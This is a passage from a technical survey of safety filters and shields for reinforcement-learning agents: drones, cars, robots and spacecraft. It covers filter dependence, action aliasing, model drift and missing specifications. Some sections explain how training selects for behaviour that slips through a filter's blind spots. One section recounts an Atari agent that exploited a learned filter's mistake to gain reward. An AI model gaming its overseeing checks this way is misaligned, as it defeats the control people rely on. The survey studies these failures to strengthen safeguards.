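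Another approach is to leave overridden steps out of the policy update. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, do this with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, in a simulated drone that must avoid other aircraft. The actions that the policy network proposes while a supervisor is steering are not used to train it. A second network, the critic, still learns to predict future reward from the whole flight, including the overridden part, so the consequences of an override can still affect what the drone learns to do before one, much as in Empirical Sarsa. The overrides in training came at random times, regardless of what the drone did, so the experiment does not show whether a drone would learn to avoid its supervisor.

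The drone's network has a memory that summarises its past observations, and this memory keeps changing while the supervisor steers. When the network regains control, its memory contains the results of the supervisor's manoeuvres. Conrad and colleagues found that interruptions made information about the task harder to recover from this memory and raised the risk of a collision afterwards, even though the network's training had included interruptions.

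The network then received two extra inputs: its own previous proposal and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. The best of three designs using these inputs reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69%, without making uninterrupted flights worse. A learner with a memory may make worse proposals after an override than before it, so a filter has to check more than whether the aircraft is in a recoverable state before returning control.

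## Should the proposer be trained with the filter in place?

Engineers can train a proposer alone in a simulator and add the filter afterwards, or keep the filter running throughout training. A proposer trained alone has never encountered an intervention, so it may keep making the same blocked proposal, like the car that lurched between braking and accelerating on its way to the wall. Keeping the filter on lets the proposer adapt to interventions and prevents accidents during training, but the proposer may come to rely on the filter.

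### Learning behind a perfect filter

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a *perfect* filter does not limit how well a learner can eventually perform, although some researchers have argued that filters do. A perfect filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest recoverable set.

Call an action safe in state s if every state it could lead to is recoverable. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the learner proposes a. A perfect filter has two properties in every recoverable state:

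- φ(s, a) is always a safe action.
- If a is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The theorem has three parts:

1. The system stays in the recoverable set throughout training, whatever the learner proposes.
2. An algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks with bounded, discounted rewards also converges behind the filter.
3. The best policy behind the filter earns as much as the best policy that never violates the specification.

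The first part follows by the same induction as in earlier sections. The second holds because the filter follows fixed rules, so the learner faces just another environment. The proof of the third part compares two equations. Let V(s) be the largest total reward that a policy can expect from state s. For policies that choose only safe actions,

V(s) = max [r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′)], over all safe actions a

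For a learner behind the filter,

V(s) = max [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ · expected V(s′)], over all proposals a

In the second equation, s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. The first property means that φ(s, a) is never an unsafe action. The second means that it can be any safe action, because proposing a safe action yields that action. Both maxima therefore cover the same actions. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, an equation of this form has only one solution, so the two values are equal.

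Suppose a car earns 1 point for braking and 3 for holding its speed. Accelerating would earn 5 but take the car out of the recoverable set, so a projection filter makes it hold its speed instead. Proposing to accelerate then earns 3 points, the same as proposing to hold speed, so training does not favor the safe proposal. Those 3 points are also the most a safe action can earn. The theorem applies to the policy and the filter together, so a policy that always proposes to accelerate still counts as optimal.

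The theorem requires training to start in a recoverable state, and the environment, rewards and filter to stay the same. The learning algorithm's own conditions, which usually include exploration, must also hold with the filter in place. The algorithms that ignore overrides have to execute every action to explore enough. This learner only has to keep proposing every action in every state it can reach, because the software records its proposals.

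A perfect filter is the hardest condition to meet, because engineers rarely know the largest recoverable set. If a filter also blocks some safe actions, then by the same argument the learner can do no better than the best policy the filter allows. For example, a filter that stopped the car from holding its speed would limit the car to 1 point.

Oh and colleagues tested the approach with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or the surrounding walls. In the other, it had to drive around a circle as fast as possible inside a walled square. The car's sensors produced at least 40 numbers per step, far too many to compute the recoverable set exactly, so the researchers trained one network to estimate which states were recoverable and another to steer the car out of danger.

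They built two filters from these networks. The first was learned and relied on the estimate. The second simulated each proposal, followed by up to 100 steps of the rescue network, and passed the proposal only if the car could reach a safe stop. Like Black-Box Simplex, the second filter checked each rescue rather than relying on the rescue network to be correct.

Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations. The learned filter allowed some, but fewer than either of the two methods without a filter. Policies trained with either filter eventually earned at least as much reward as those trained without one. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter also made learning faster and led to the highest final reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the learner from wasting time on crashes. Since neither filter was perfect, these results support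 the practical method more than the theorem.

### When a policy comes to depend on the filter

A policy is *dependent* on a filter if it needs the filter to behave safely or succeed. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) is the most extensive early test of dependence. It trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and training method, then tested each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

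In the main task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches. The reward for docking was 1 point, and some agents lost 0.001 points for every step on which the filter intervened. The table shows results for agents trained with PPO.

| Task | Filter | Penalty | Success with filter | Success without filter | Violations per run without filter |
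|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Simplex, simulated rescue | No | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| 2D | Simplex, simulated rescue | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| 3D | Simplex, simulated rescue | No | 0.50 | 0.44 | 152 |
| 3D | Simplex, simulated rescue | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 2D | Simplex, precomputed region | No | 0.85 | 0.83 | 155 |
| 2D | Simplex, precomputed region | Yes | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 2D | Projection, precomputed region | No | 0.96 | 0.23 | 127 |
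| 2D | Projection, precomputed region | Yes | 0.93 | 0.80 | 153 |

In the first row, removing the filter lowered the success rate from 0.92 to 0.34. The penalty reduced this drop but did not eliminate it, and it also lowered success with the filter. In three dimensions, the penalised agents did well with or without the filter. Dependence on the filter also varied between agents that differed only in their random seed.

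An agent can depend on its filter to avoid violations even if its success rate barely falls without it. The unpenalised agents in the fifth row docked almost as often without their filter as with it, but without it they committed 155 violations in an average run of 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty committed about one.

Hamilton and colleagues write that dependence can arise only in agents trained with a filter, but their appendix shows a similar drop for agents trained without one. In the 2D task with the simulated rescue, these agents succeeded in 73% of runs when the researchers added the filter for testing, and in 27% without it. Their reward included no penalty for speeding, so they too had never learned the speed limit. Agents that trained without a filter but were penalized for actual violations succeeded in 91% of runs with the filter and 93% without it. The poor results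 without a filter may therefore be due more to the missing penalty than to training with the filter.

The study provides little evidence about off-policy algorithms. It included only one, SAC, and agents trained with it rarely docked under any training method, possibly because the designers had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind.

A car that depends on the filter obeys the specification as reliably as a careful one, as long as the filter is always present and correct. Dependence becomes dangerous when someone switches the filter off, when the filter answers too late, or when its model or sensors are wrong. Suppose a braking program fails on one in every 10,000 approaches to a wall. A car that always relies on the program will crash each time the program fails, but a car that would have stopped by itself 99% of the time will crash on only one approach in a million, provided the two kinds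 of failure are unrelated.

A dependent policy may also spend more time at the filter's limits, where small errors matter most. On the wet road in the earlier example, the car needed 50 metres to stop, but the braking program was based on a stopping distance of 25. A driver who habitually started braking at 60 metres would never have discovered the error.

### Why blocked proposals teach the learner so little

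*Action aliasing* occurs when a filter turns many proposals into the same executed action, which hides their differences from the learner. Suppose a filter limits a car's acceleration to 1 metre per second squared, and the best acceleration for the task is 0.5. An executed acceleration of *a* earns 1 − (*a* − 0.5)² points. The last column subtracts a penalty of 0.1 times the squared difference between the proposed and executed accelerations.

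| Proposed | Executed | Points | Points after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Learning algorithms usually improve a policy through small changes. A learner that currently proposes 3 might also try 2.9 and 3.1, but all three earn 0.75 points, so neither change improves its reward, and it may never discover that 0.5 is better. With the penalty, each step towards 1 earns more, and below 1 the ordinary reward keeps rising as the proposal approaches 0.5.

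When an action has several components, such as steering and acceleration, a projection filter removes only part of the learner's feedback. The feedback no longer shows how far outside the safe set a proposal was, but it still distinguishes between points along the set's edge. The learner loses more information at a corner of the set, where the filter maps a whole wedge of proposals to the same action.

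A Simplex filter also gives many proposals the same result, but this result is often worse than the best safe action. In the earlier example, a filter that replaced acceleration with braking would earn the car 1 point instead of 3, so the learner would have a reason to hold its speed. This may partly explain why the projection filter produced the largest drop in the docking table. Hamilton and colleagues offer a different explanation: a Simplex filter waits until the last moment to intervene, which gives the learner more varied experience.

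*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with a projection filter. In the first, the filter is part of the environment. The learner proposes an action, observes the result, and has to work out the filter's effect from experience. In the second, the filter is part of the policy. The training software treats it as the last layer of the network and calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action.

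Both methods have the same best achievable reward, but aliasing affects them differently. In the earlier example, the car proposes 3 and executes 1. If the filter is part of the environment, the critic, which predicts future reward, should learn that all proposals above 1 are equally good. A perfect critic would then give the policy no direction in which to improve, though a real critic's errors may happen to push the policy back towards the safe set.

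If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions, and its gradient can correctly indicate that less acceleration would be better. To update the policy, the software multiplies that gradient by the effect of the proposal on the executed action. Above the limit that effect is zero, because the filter reduces proposals of 3 and 2.9 to the same executed value of 1. The product is then also zero, so the critic's gradient doesn't change the policy, however accurate the critic is.

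Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two methods produce identical updates for algorithms such as A2C, whose critic estimates the value of states instead of actions. The distinction between the methods does matter for TD3, whose policy always gives the same action in a given state.

### Penalties that restore the signal

When the filter is part of the environment, designers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, as in the last column of the car's table:

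penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. Because the critic predicts future penalties, training also discourages the learner from entering states that lead to interventions later.

When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not solve the problem, because the gradient is still multiplied by zero. One established remedy adds the squared difference between the proposal and the filtered action to the policy's loss. This pushes an unsafe proposal only as far as the edge of the safe set, and it ignores later interventions. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the total of all future penalties for each proposal. This critic evaluates the proposal before it is filtered, so its gradient does not pass through the filter.

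They tested these methods on four simulated tasks, with seven training runs per method. The table gives the average total reward for TD3, where numbers closer to zero are better. The columns with a remedy show the best average among the settings tried.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
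| Stabilising a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigating around obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the filter in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and some training runs never converged. With a remedy, it matched or beat the penalised alternative on every task, according to the researchers' statistical tests. The comparison slightly favours the last column because it shows the best of eight settings instead of four. Training with the filter in the policy took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long, because the software had to calculate how the filter responds to small changes in each proposal.

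The right penalty depends on where the best actions lie. In the pendulum task, the best position is well inside the safe set. A2C averaged −177 without a penalty, with 170 interventions per run. A penalty weight of 0.5 improved the average to −25, with fewer than one intervention per run, but a weight of 2 lowered it to −156.

In the navigation task, an obstacle always stood between the robot and its goal, so the shortest safe route passed close to the edge of the safe set. Penalizing interventions made A2C worse at every penalty weight. Its average fell from −19 without a penalty to −56 with a weight of 2, and interventions rose from 57 to 100 per run. The penalty can therefore disrupt learning so badly that interventions become more frequent.

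Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how the size of the penalty affects dependence. They trained a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the drone could not follow it perfectly without breaking a limit. The maximum score was 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| With filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
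| With filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| With filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| With filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |
| Without filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 |

The weight of 1 gave the highest score with the filter, but the drone could barely follow the path without it. Raising the weight to 10 lowered the filtered score by less than 2% and made the average scores with and without the filter equal. But scores still varied much more without the filter. Every version of the drone also broke its limits when it flew without one, so the penalties had taught it to follow the path unaided but not to satisfy the specification.

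### What each training choice buys and costs

Training without a filter and adding it later is the simplest choice, and the resulting policy can perform its task without the filter. However, the policy has never adapted to interventions, and it commits many violations during training. In the drone experiment, policies trained without a filter broke a limit on 67% to 83% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for those trained with one. So many violations may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a real machine.

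The drone needed 2.5 times fewer training steps to pass a score of 200 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues combined the filter with penalties and started every run in a recoverable state. Each step took about five times as long to compute, so in a fast simulator the filter could still make training slower overall. Needing fewer steps matters more when each step is slow even without the filter. For tests on a real drone, the team trained with a more detailed simulator, where the filter added only about 13% to the time per step. The best policy trained with the filter then scored 316 out of 375 on the real drone. Policies trained without it scored 264, or 312 if training penalised violations. Much of the benefit therefore came from penalising unsafe behaviour in some form.

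Training with a filter but without penalties suits a machine whose filter will always be present. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a learned filter. The policy's reward depends only on the task, and safety affects the policy only through the filter's changes to its actions. In one test, a moving object had to stay within a distance of 1 from the centre of its starting area, although the reward was highest at a distance of 2. The object never left the permitted area when it started from a recoverable state. The policy's average total reward was −220.6, close to the −219.4 of the mathematically best controller.

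Zhang and colleagues also tested a policy that did not learn through the filter. The object's reward fell to −230.5 and its safety rate to 97.5%. On a circle-driving task like the one in Safety Gymnasium, the reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0. The learned filter was reusable, since a new policy trained through a fixed copy of it did almost as well as the original.

The same method worked on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk without entering protected areas. The robot stayed out of them in 99.95% of runs and earned 97% as much reward as it did without a filter. When the researchers pushed it hard at the start, it stayed out in 85% of runs, sometimes by falling away from the protected area, compared with 22% without a filter. Zhang and colleagues cite the theorem about perfect filters but say it does not guarantee their system's safety, because their filter is a learned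 approximation.

The drawback of this approach is that the reward doesn't train the policy to behave safely without the filter. In the first test, the reward favors moving the object to a distance of 2, and only the filter keeps it within 1. Penalizing interventions can train the policy to stop at the limit, but the penalty needs careful tuning and can reduce performance when the best safe actions lie close to that limit. Engineers who expect the filter to fail occasionally can test the policy without it in a simulator, counting violations as well as successes, and raise the penalty until the loss in filtered performance outweighs the gain in safety without the filter.

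## What happens when the filter's own model is wrong?

A filter's safety proof holds only if its model matches the real system. Take the car that approaches a wall at 10 metres per second and asks to accelerate for half a second. Its decision module assumes that the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, so it passes the request if the wall is at least 17.35 metres away. Suppose the brakes have worn and manage only 4. A car that passes the check at exactly 17.35 metres has 12.1 metres left when the brakes come on, and is travelling at 11 metres per second. It hits the wall at

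√(11² − 2 × 4 × 12.1) ≈ 4.9 metres per second.

With the true figure, the module would have required about 20.4 metres, so the error matters only if the proposer makes this request between 17.35 and 20.4 metres from the wall. A cautious proposer that always starts slowing at 30 metres never makes the request in that range. A proposer that earns reward for speed learns to brake as late as the filter allows, so the error affects almost every approach.

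This range of distances is a *blind spot*, a situation in which the filter passes a harmful proposal.

### How a learner reaches a blind spot

The filter's model can fail through *drift*, in which the policy changes during training and begins to visit states that the model never covered. Suppose engineers measure the brakes at speeds up to 10 metres per second, and the policy later learns to drive at 20, where the brakes overheat and weaken. The policy drives faster because speed earns reward, and it gains nothing from the weaker brakes.

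The other route is *selection*, in which reward favours the filter's mistakes. A learner tries many variants of a behaviour, the filter blocks most of them, and training reinforces any that pass and earn more. Suppose each harmful variant independently has a 0.1% chance of passing. If the learner tries 1,000 of them, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a filter blocks 99.9% of harmful variants and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 5,000 variants gets through is over 99%. Real variants often resemble each other, so a thousand attempts may amount to far fewer independent ones. But the learner needs to find only one variant that gets through, and the agent may then use it all the time, even though the filter blocks 99.9% of the others.

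Training selects for harmful behaviour only if that behaviour increases reward. If the car loses more reward by hitting the wall than it gains by braking late, training will steer it away from the blind spot after enough crashes. This correction can fail when the error is rare. Suppose late braking earns 1 extra point per approach, a crash subtracts 500, and the brakes are weak on one approach in 1,000. Late braking still gains half a point on average, so training favours it.

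When the filter's model is wrong because the policy has drifted into situations the model wasn't trained on, engineers can often repair it by collecting data there. If training has selected for behavior that exploits the model's errors, they also have to expect further training to search for new errors in the repaired filter.

### A model that fitted only one policy

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured drift in simulated quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. Their filter is a projection filter like the one that made the car brake gently, except that it predicts the next state with a model fitted to recorded flights. A *Koopman model* adds extra quantities, calculated from the state, to the list of measurements. The enlarged list, z, then changes in a nearly linear way:

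z′ ≈ Az + Ba

Here a is the action, z′ is the list one step later, and the fitting software estimates the matrices A and B.

Since the model is approximate, the filter adds a margin, ρ, to its usual constraint:

predicted h(s′) ≥ (1 − η) h(s) + ρ

If the true h(s′) is at most ρ below the prediction, it is still at least (1 − η) h(s), and the drone stays in the safe set. Kushwaha and Biron set the margin ρ at least as large as the model's error on 95% of the steps in a separate set of recorded flights. The margin's *coverage* is the share of steps on which the error stays within it.

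Coverage was still about 0.95 on new flights by the policy that had collected the data, but it was much lower on policies trained with reinforcement learning. The table also includes two simulated running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, and shows the effect of collecting richer data.

| Task | Median coverage, original data | Median coverage, richer data | Lowest coverage, original data | Lowest coverage, richer data |
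|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in 2D, holding position | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Quadrotor in 2D, following a path | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, holding position | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Quadrotor in 3D, following a path | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Walker | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Coverage fell as a policy's actions moved away from those of the data-collecting policy in the same states, the pattern drift would produce. The cause lay in the recorded flights, where the collecting policy had made only tiny random changes to its commands, so about 97% of the variation in the commands followed the state. The fitting software could not separate the effect of a motor from the effect of the state in which the policy used it. Similarly, if a driver brakes only when going uphill, a recording cannot show how much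 of the slowing comes from the brakes and how much from the hill. For the 3D quadrotor, the model overestimated one motor's effect on vertical speed by 352% and had another motor pushing in the wrong direction. Its predictions were still accurate for the collecting policy's own commands, so a test on that policy's flights did not reveal the problem.

To collect the richer data, the researchers made the random changes much larger, so the recordings included many commands the policy would not have chosen. Median coverage on the quadrotors rose to between 0.88 and 0.96. The remaining low values came from extreme policies that pushed the motors to their limits. Coverage improved less on the running robots, which Kushwaha and Biron take as a sign that the model still describes contact with the ground poorly.

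Widening the margins without improving the model restored coverage, but the margins had to be 5 to 13 times as large. In one of the two tasks tested, the largest correction the motors could make to the altitude constraint in one step was then only 0.71 times the margin, so the filter can require a correction that the drone cannot perform.

### Errors near the limit

Low coverage does not always lead to accidents. Kushwaha and Biron prove that an error larger than the margin breaks the filter's condition only if it also exceeds any extra room the action leaves. A policy that stays far from its limits can therefore be safe with a poor model, but one that operates at the limit needs accurate predictions at almost every step.

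The quadrotors, trained with the richer model in the filter, were close to a limit on at most 3% of steps. The running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, earned more reward by moving faster, up to a speed limit that the filter enforced. Walker was close to that limit on 69% of steps and HalfCheetah on 99%. On those steps, the margin covered 97% of the harmful errors for Walker and 95% for HalfCheetah. This was about what the designers had intended, but small failure rates add up over a long run. When Kushwaha and Biron tested the policies with the margins left over from training, Walker broke the speed limit in 80% of episodes and HalfCheetah in 28%.

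The researchers therefore stopped relying on the model's accuracy and tested the policy and filter together:

1. Before testing, they chose an acceptable risk of 5% per episode and a list of margins, usually from eight times the original down to zero.
2. They ran 300 new episodes with the first margin on the list.
3. If no more than eight episodes were unsafe, that margin passed and they tested the next one.
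4. They stopped at the first failure and kept the last margin that had passed.

If a margin's true risk were above 5%, it would have less than a 5% chance of producing few enough unsafe episodes to pass. The procedure can return such a margin only if the first such margin on the list passes by luck, so testing several margins does not increase the chance of a mistake. This holds however wrong the filter's model is.

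Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 received a certificate. Each of these was run for 200 more episodes, and none was unsafe more than 4% of the time. The certified margins reduced the share of unsafe episodes to 0.1% for both running robots, Walker and HalfCheetah, but their average rewards also fell. Walker's fell from 2,546 to 318 because it now moved slowly, and HalfCheetah's fell from 2,710 to 1,878.

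A certificate of this kind puts an upper limit on how often violations happen, which is weaker than proving that they never do. It also covers only one fixed policy under the conditions of the test, so further training invalidates it. Those conditions are easy to get wrong. Kushwaha and Biron had to repeat every experiment from an earlier version of their study, partly because the benchmark had started many flights outside the permitted angles without warning.

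With 5% added weight, the quadrotor broke its altitude limit in every 3D episode. It still did so when the researchers replaced the fitted model with the simulator's own equations for a drone of normal weight, which were at least ten times as accurate. The motors could produce only 10% more thrust than the drone needed to hover, and the added weight used up half of that. Engineers can design certification tests only for disturbances they have thought of. When the team included the heavier drone and several other disturbances in the tests, the procedure chose larger margins, and the heavier drone then failed in 0% to 16% of episodes.

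A larger margin also does not help if the filter does not look far enough ahead. In another task, a robot ran along a corridor and had to turn before it could push itself away from a wall. The filter checked only the next step, and the robot was unsafe in 26% of episodes. An unfiltered policy that learned from a penalty for violations was unsafe in 16%.

### An agent that found a learned filter's mistake

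Reward favored behavior that exploited a filter's error in an older experiment with Atari games. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted agents to learn these games without ever causing outcomes that the researchers had declared catastrophic. A person watched an agent play for about four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over as the filter, though nobody had verified it.

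In *Road Runner*, the player runs away from a coyote, and losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe. But dying at the right moment could raise the agent's score, because it made the agent repeat part of that level, where it could earn more points than on the second. The learned filter blocked the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent began moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the coyote to kill it. This position looked different from the others, which is presumably why the filter's network misjudged it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no filter.

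The filter had also failed a few times earlier in training, but the agent's score fell during those failures and they did not last. The later failure raised the score, and the agent kept repeating it.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the filter's 20,000 training frames and trained it again. An agent without a filter died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. The original filter reduced this to 0.002, and the retrained filter reduced it to 0.0001, which is still one death in every 10,000 frames.

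In *Pong*, the catastrophe was much simpler, just the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen. The learned filter blocked every attempt, even by an agent that had previously earned rewards for going there. Selection can't favor exploiting the filter's mistakes if the agent can't reach any. A verified filter with a correct model makes no such mistakes about the harms in its specification, but the braking program with the wrong figure does.

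Saunders and colleagues also calculated why it is hard to remove a learned filter's last mistakes by watching the agent. The time a person needs is

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In *Pong*, collecting 120 catastrophic examples took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one catastrophe per 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic, so collecting 120 examples from it would take about 110 days.

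In this scheme the agent also received a penalty whenever the filter blocked it. Such penalties can reduce an agent's dependence on a filter, but they apply only to the harmful proposals that the filter detects, so the agent has a relatively stronger incentive to make the ones the filter misses.

### Wrong or missing sensor data

A correct model still gives wrong answers if it starts from the wrong state. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, concludes that rule-based and formal checks can give strong guarantees only when the state estimates, criteria and assumptions about motion are accurate.

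If engineers know how large a sensor's error can be, they can plan for the worst case. Suppose the car's brakes work as expected, but the distance reading may be up to 1 metre too long and the speed reading up to 0.5 metres per second too low. When the sensors show 10 metres per second, the car may actually be travelling at 10.5. It would cover 5.5 metres while accelerating and 13.2 while braking. Adding 1 metre for the distance error gives 19.7 metres, so the module should require that much instead of 17.35.

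Such allowances are harder to make when a robot has to steer. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) compares two kinds of filter. Filters that use a single estimate of the state tend to allow collisions as the estimate gets worse. Filters that look for an action that is safe in every state the robot might be in become too cautious when it is unclear which way to go around an obstacle. For example, a robot heading for a pillar may be slightly to the left or right of the pillar's centre. Steering left is safe in one case and steering right in the other, but perhaps neither is safe in both, so the filter may have to stop the robot.

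When a neural network estimates the state from sensor data such as camera images, the size of its error may be unknown. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) points out that this error depends on the true state, and that acting on the estimate without allowing for the error can break the safety constraint. A fixed allowance protects the robot only while the error stays below it, so the paper proposes a filter that adapts when the measurements are unlike the network's training data.

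Sensors may also provide too little information to identify the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that tracks every state consistent with the agent's past actions and observations. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of those states.

Suppose the warehouse robot's sensor cannot distinguish the dock from the hall. The robot may go either way in the dock, but only back in the hall, because going forward there leads onto the icy ramp. A shield that used only the current reading would have to forbid "forward" in both places, and the robot would never leave the dock. If the shield also records that the robot started in the dock and has gone forward once, it can infer that the robot is in the hall. If the wheels sometimes spin, the robot might still be in the dock after that move,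 so the shield must track both possibilities and allow only "back". Going back leads to the dock from either place, which removes the uncertainty.

The shield's model does not need the probability of each result, but it must include every result that can happen. If the model leaves one out, the shield may exclude the robot's true position from its list of possible positions. Carr and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with models that met this condition. One learning algorithm broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with it. In one task, the robot had to avoid a faster robot that it could see only at close range. At one point the shield blocked the moves that might have caused a collision, and the robot scanned the whole area instead, which narrowed down where the other robot could be.

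### Filters that widen their margins

A filter can adjust its margin while it runs. Kushwaha and Biron did this during training for the running robots. When the model's error was larger than the margin, the software increased the margin by 0.95 times a small constant, and otherwise it reduced the margin by 0.05 times the same constant. The increases and reductions balance when the margin covers 95% of errors. With this rule, the trained Walker broke its speed limit on 2.4% of steps, compared with 31.9% with a fixed margin. For HalfCheetah, the figures were 0.0% and 72.3%. But the rule controls only the long-run average, and it reacts to errors after they have happened, which is too late for a car that hits the wall on its first error.

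Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, widen the margin before an error occurs, whenever the situation looks unfamiliar to the policy. They tested this with a simulated racing car whose filter assumed a friction of 1.05. In half of the tests, they lowered the true friction to 0.6 without changing the filter's model. The filter limited the fraction of the safety margin that the car could use up in one step (η in the earlier braking example). A cautious version fixed this limit at 0.08 and a permissive version fixed it at 0.55. A third version varied the limit between these values, lowering it when a neural network reproduced the car's sensor readings poorly, which suggested that the readings were unlike the training data. Each version drove 60 laps at each level of friction.

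| Filter | Crashes, expected friction | Lap time (s) | Crashes, low friction | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 | 60 | – |
| Cautious | 0 | 31.4 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 | 10 | 31.9 |
| Adjusted | 0 | 30.2 | 0 | 30.8 |

At the expected friction, the safety proof covers every setting between the two extremes, so a misleading signal from the network could only cause delays. At low friction there was no proof, and the wider margin prevented the crashes.

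The network could not detect the loss of friction. It helped because the test tracks had sharper corners than the training tracks, and the car was most likely to slide in those corners. On a slippery but familiar stretch of road, the readings would look normal and the filter would stay permissive. Borquez and Fisac state this condition and describe their results as preliminary. They also trained the policy without this filter, so the policy had no chance to adapt to it. A policy trained with the filter might learn to prefer familiar-looking situations, where the filter intervenes less.

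### Filters that re-estimate their model

Another approach is to improve the filter's model with data from the learner. Simply replacing each unknown probability with its observed frequency is risky because statistical errors then undermine the shield's guarantee, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note. Suppose the warehouse robot slides 10% of the time when it tries to go back on the ice. It has a 12% chance of not sliding at all in 20 attempts, and if that happens, a shield that uses the observed frequency would treat the ramp as harmless.

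In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) usually keep a range for each probability instead. Their software starts with the possible results of each action but not their probabilities. It updates the ranges every 1,000 training episodes and computes a new shield for the worst case within them. In one of their five simulated tasks, an agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, 99.2% of the trained agent's runs ended in a violation. With the updated shield, about 4% did, and the average reward fell from 30 to 8.

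In this design, the reward affects the filter as well as the proposer, because the learner collects the filter's data. The agent visits high-reward states more often, so the filter's uncertainty ranges for those states narrow, and it comes to rate them as safer than states it has little data about. In a task where one aircraft had to avoid another, the agent found an imperfect route early on, and the filter later kept it there even though a safer route might have existed. Assuming the worst case therefore did not always lead to a safer policy.

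Updating the shield more often did not reliably help either. In the aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9% of runs with updates every 250 episodes and in 7.0% with updates every 2,000. In the gravity well task, it was unsafe in 0.0% of runs with updates every 250 episodes and in 8.2% with updates every 2,000, but the frequently updated shield was so restrictive that the agent earned almost no reward.

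If a shield blocks an action because it has too little data about it, the agent can't collect that data, and the action may stay blocked forever. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent take a random, unshielded action on 5% of training steps. This method does not suit a car that has to stop before a wall, and neither do the deliberately failed interruptions that Orseau and Armstrong proposed.

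## What happens when the harm is missing from the specification?

Even with a correct model and accurate sensors, a filter does nothing about a harm that its specification omits, such as the danger to the cyclist behind the braking car.

Suppose a building has ten electric heaters on a supply that can safely deliver 15 kilowatts (kW). A learned controller sets the heaters and earns reward for warm rooms. Engineers have verified that a filter keeps each heater at or below 2 kW. On a cold morning the controller requests 2 kW for every heater. Each request passes, the total reaches 20 kW, and the supply cable overheats. The filter worked as verified, and a better model of each heater would not have prevented the overheating, because the specification didn't limit total power.

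The engineers now add a rule that the total must never exceed 15 kW. The controller can run seven heaters at full power and an eighth at half power, which leaves two switched off. If the reward is the average room temperature, training favours switching off the heaters in the rooms that lose heat fastest, because a kilowatt raises the temperature least there. If the water pipes run through one of those rooms, they may freeze. Before this rule, the controller had no reason to leave any room cold, so fixing the first harm made frozen pipes more likely.

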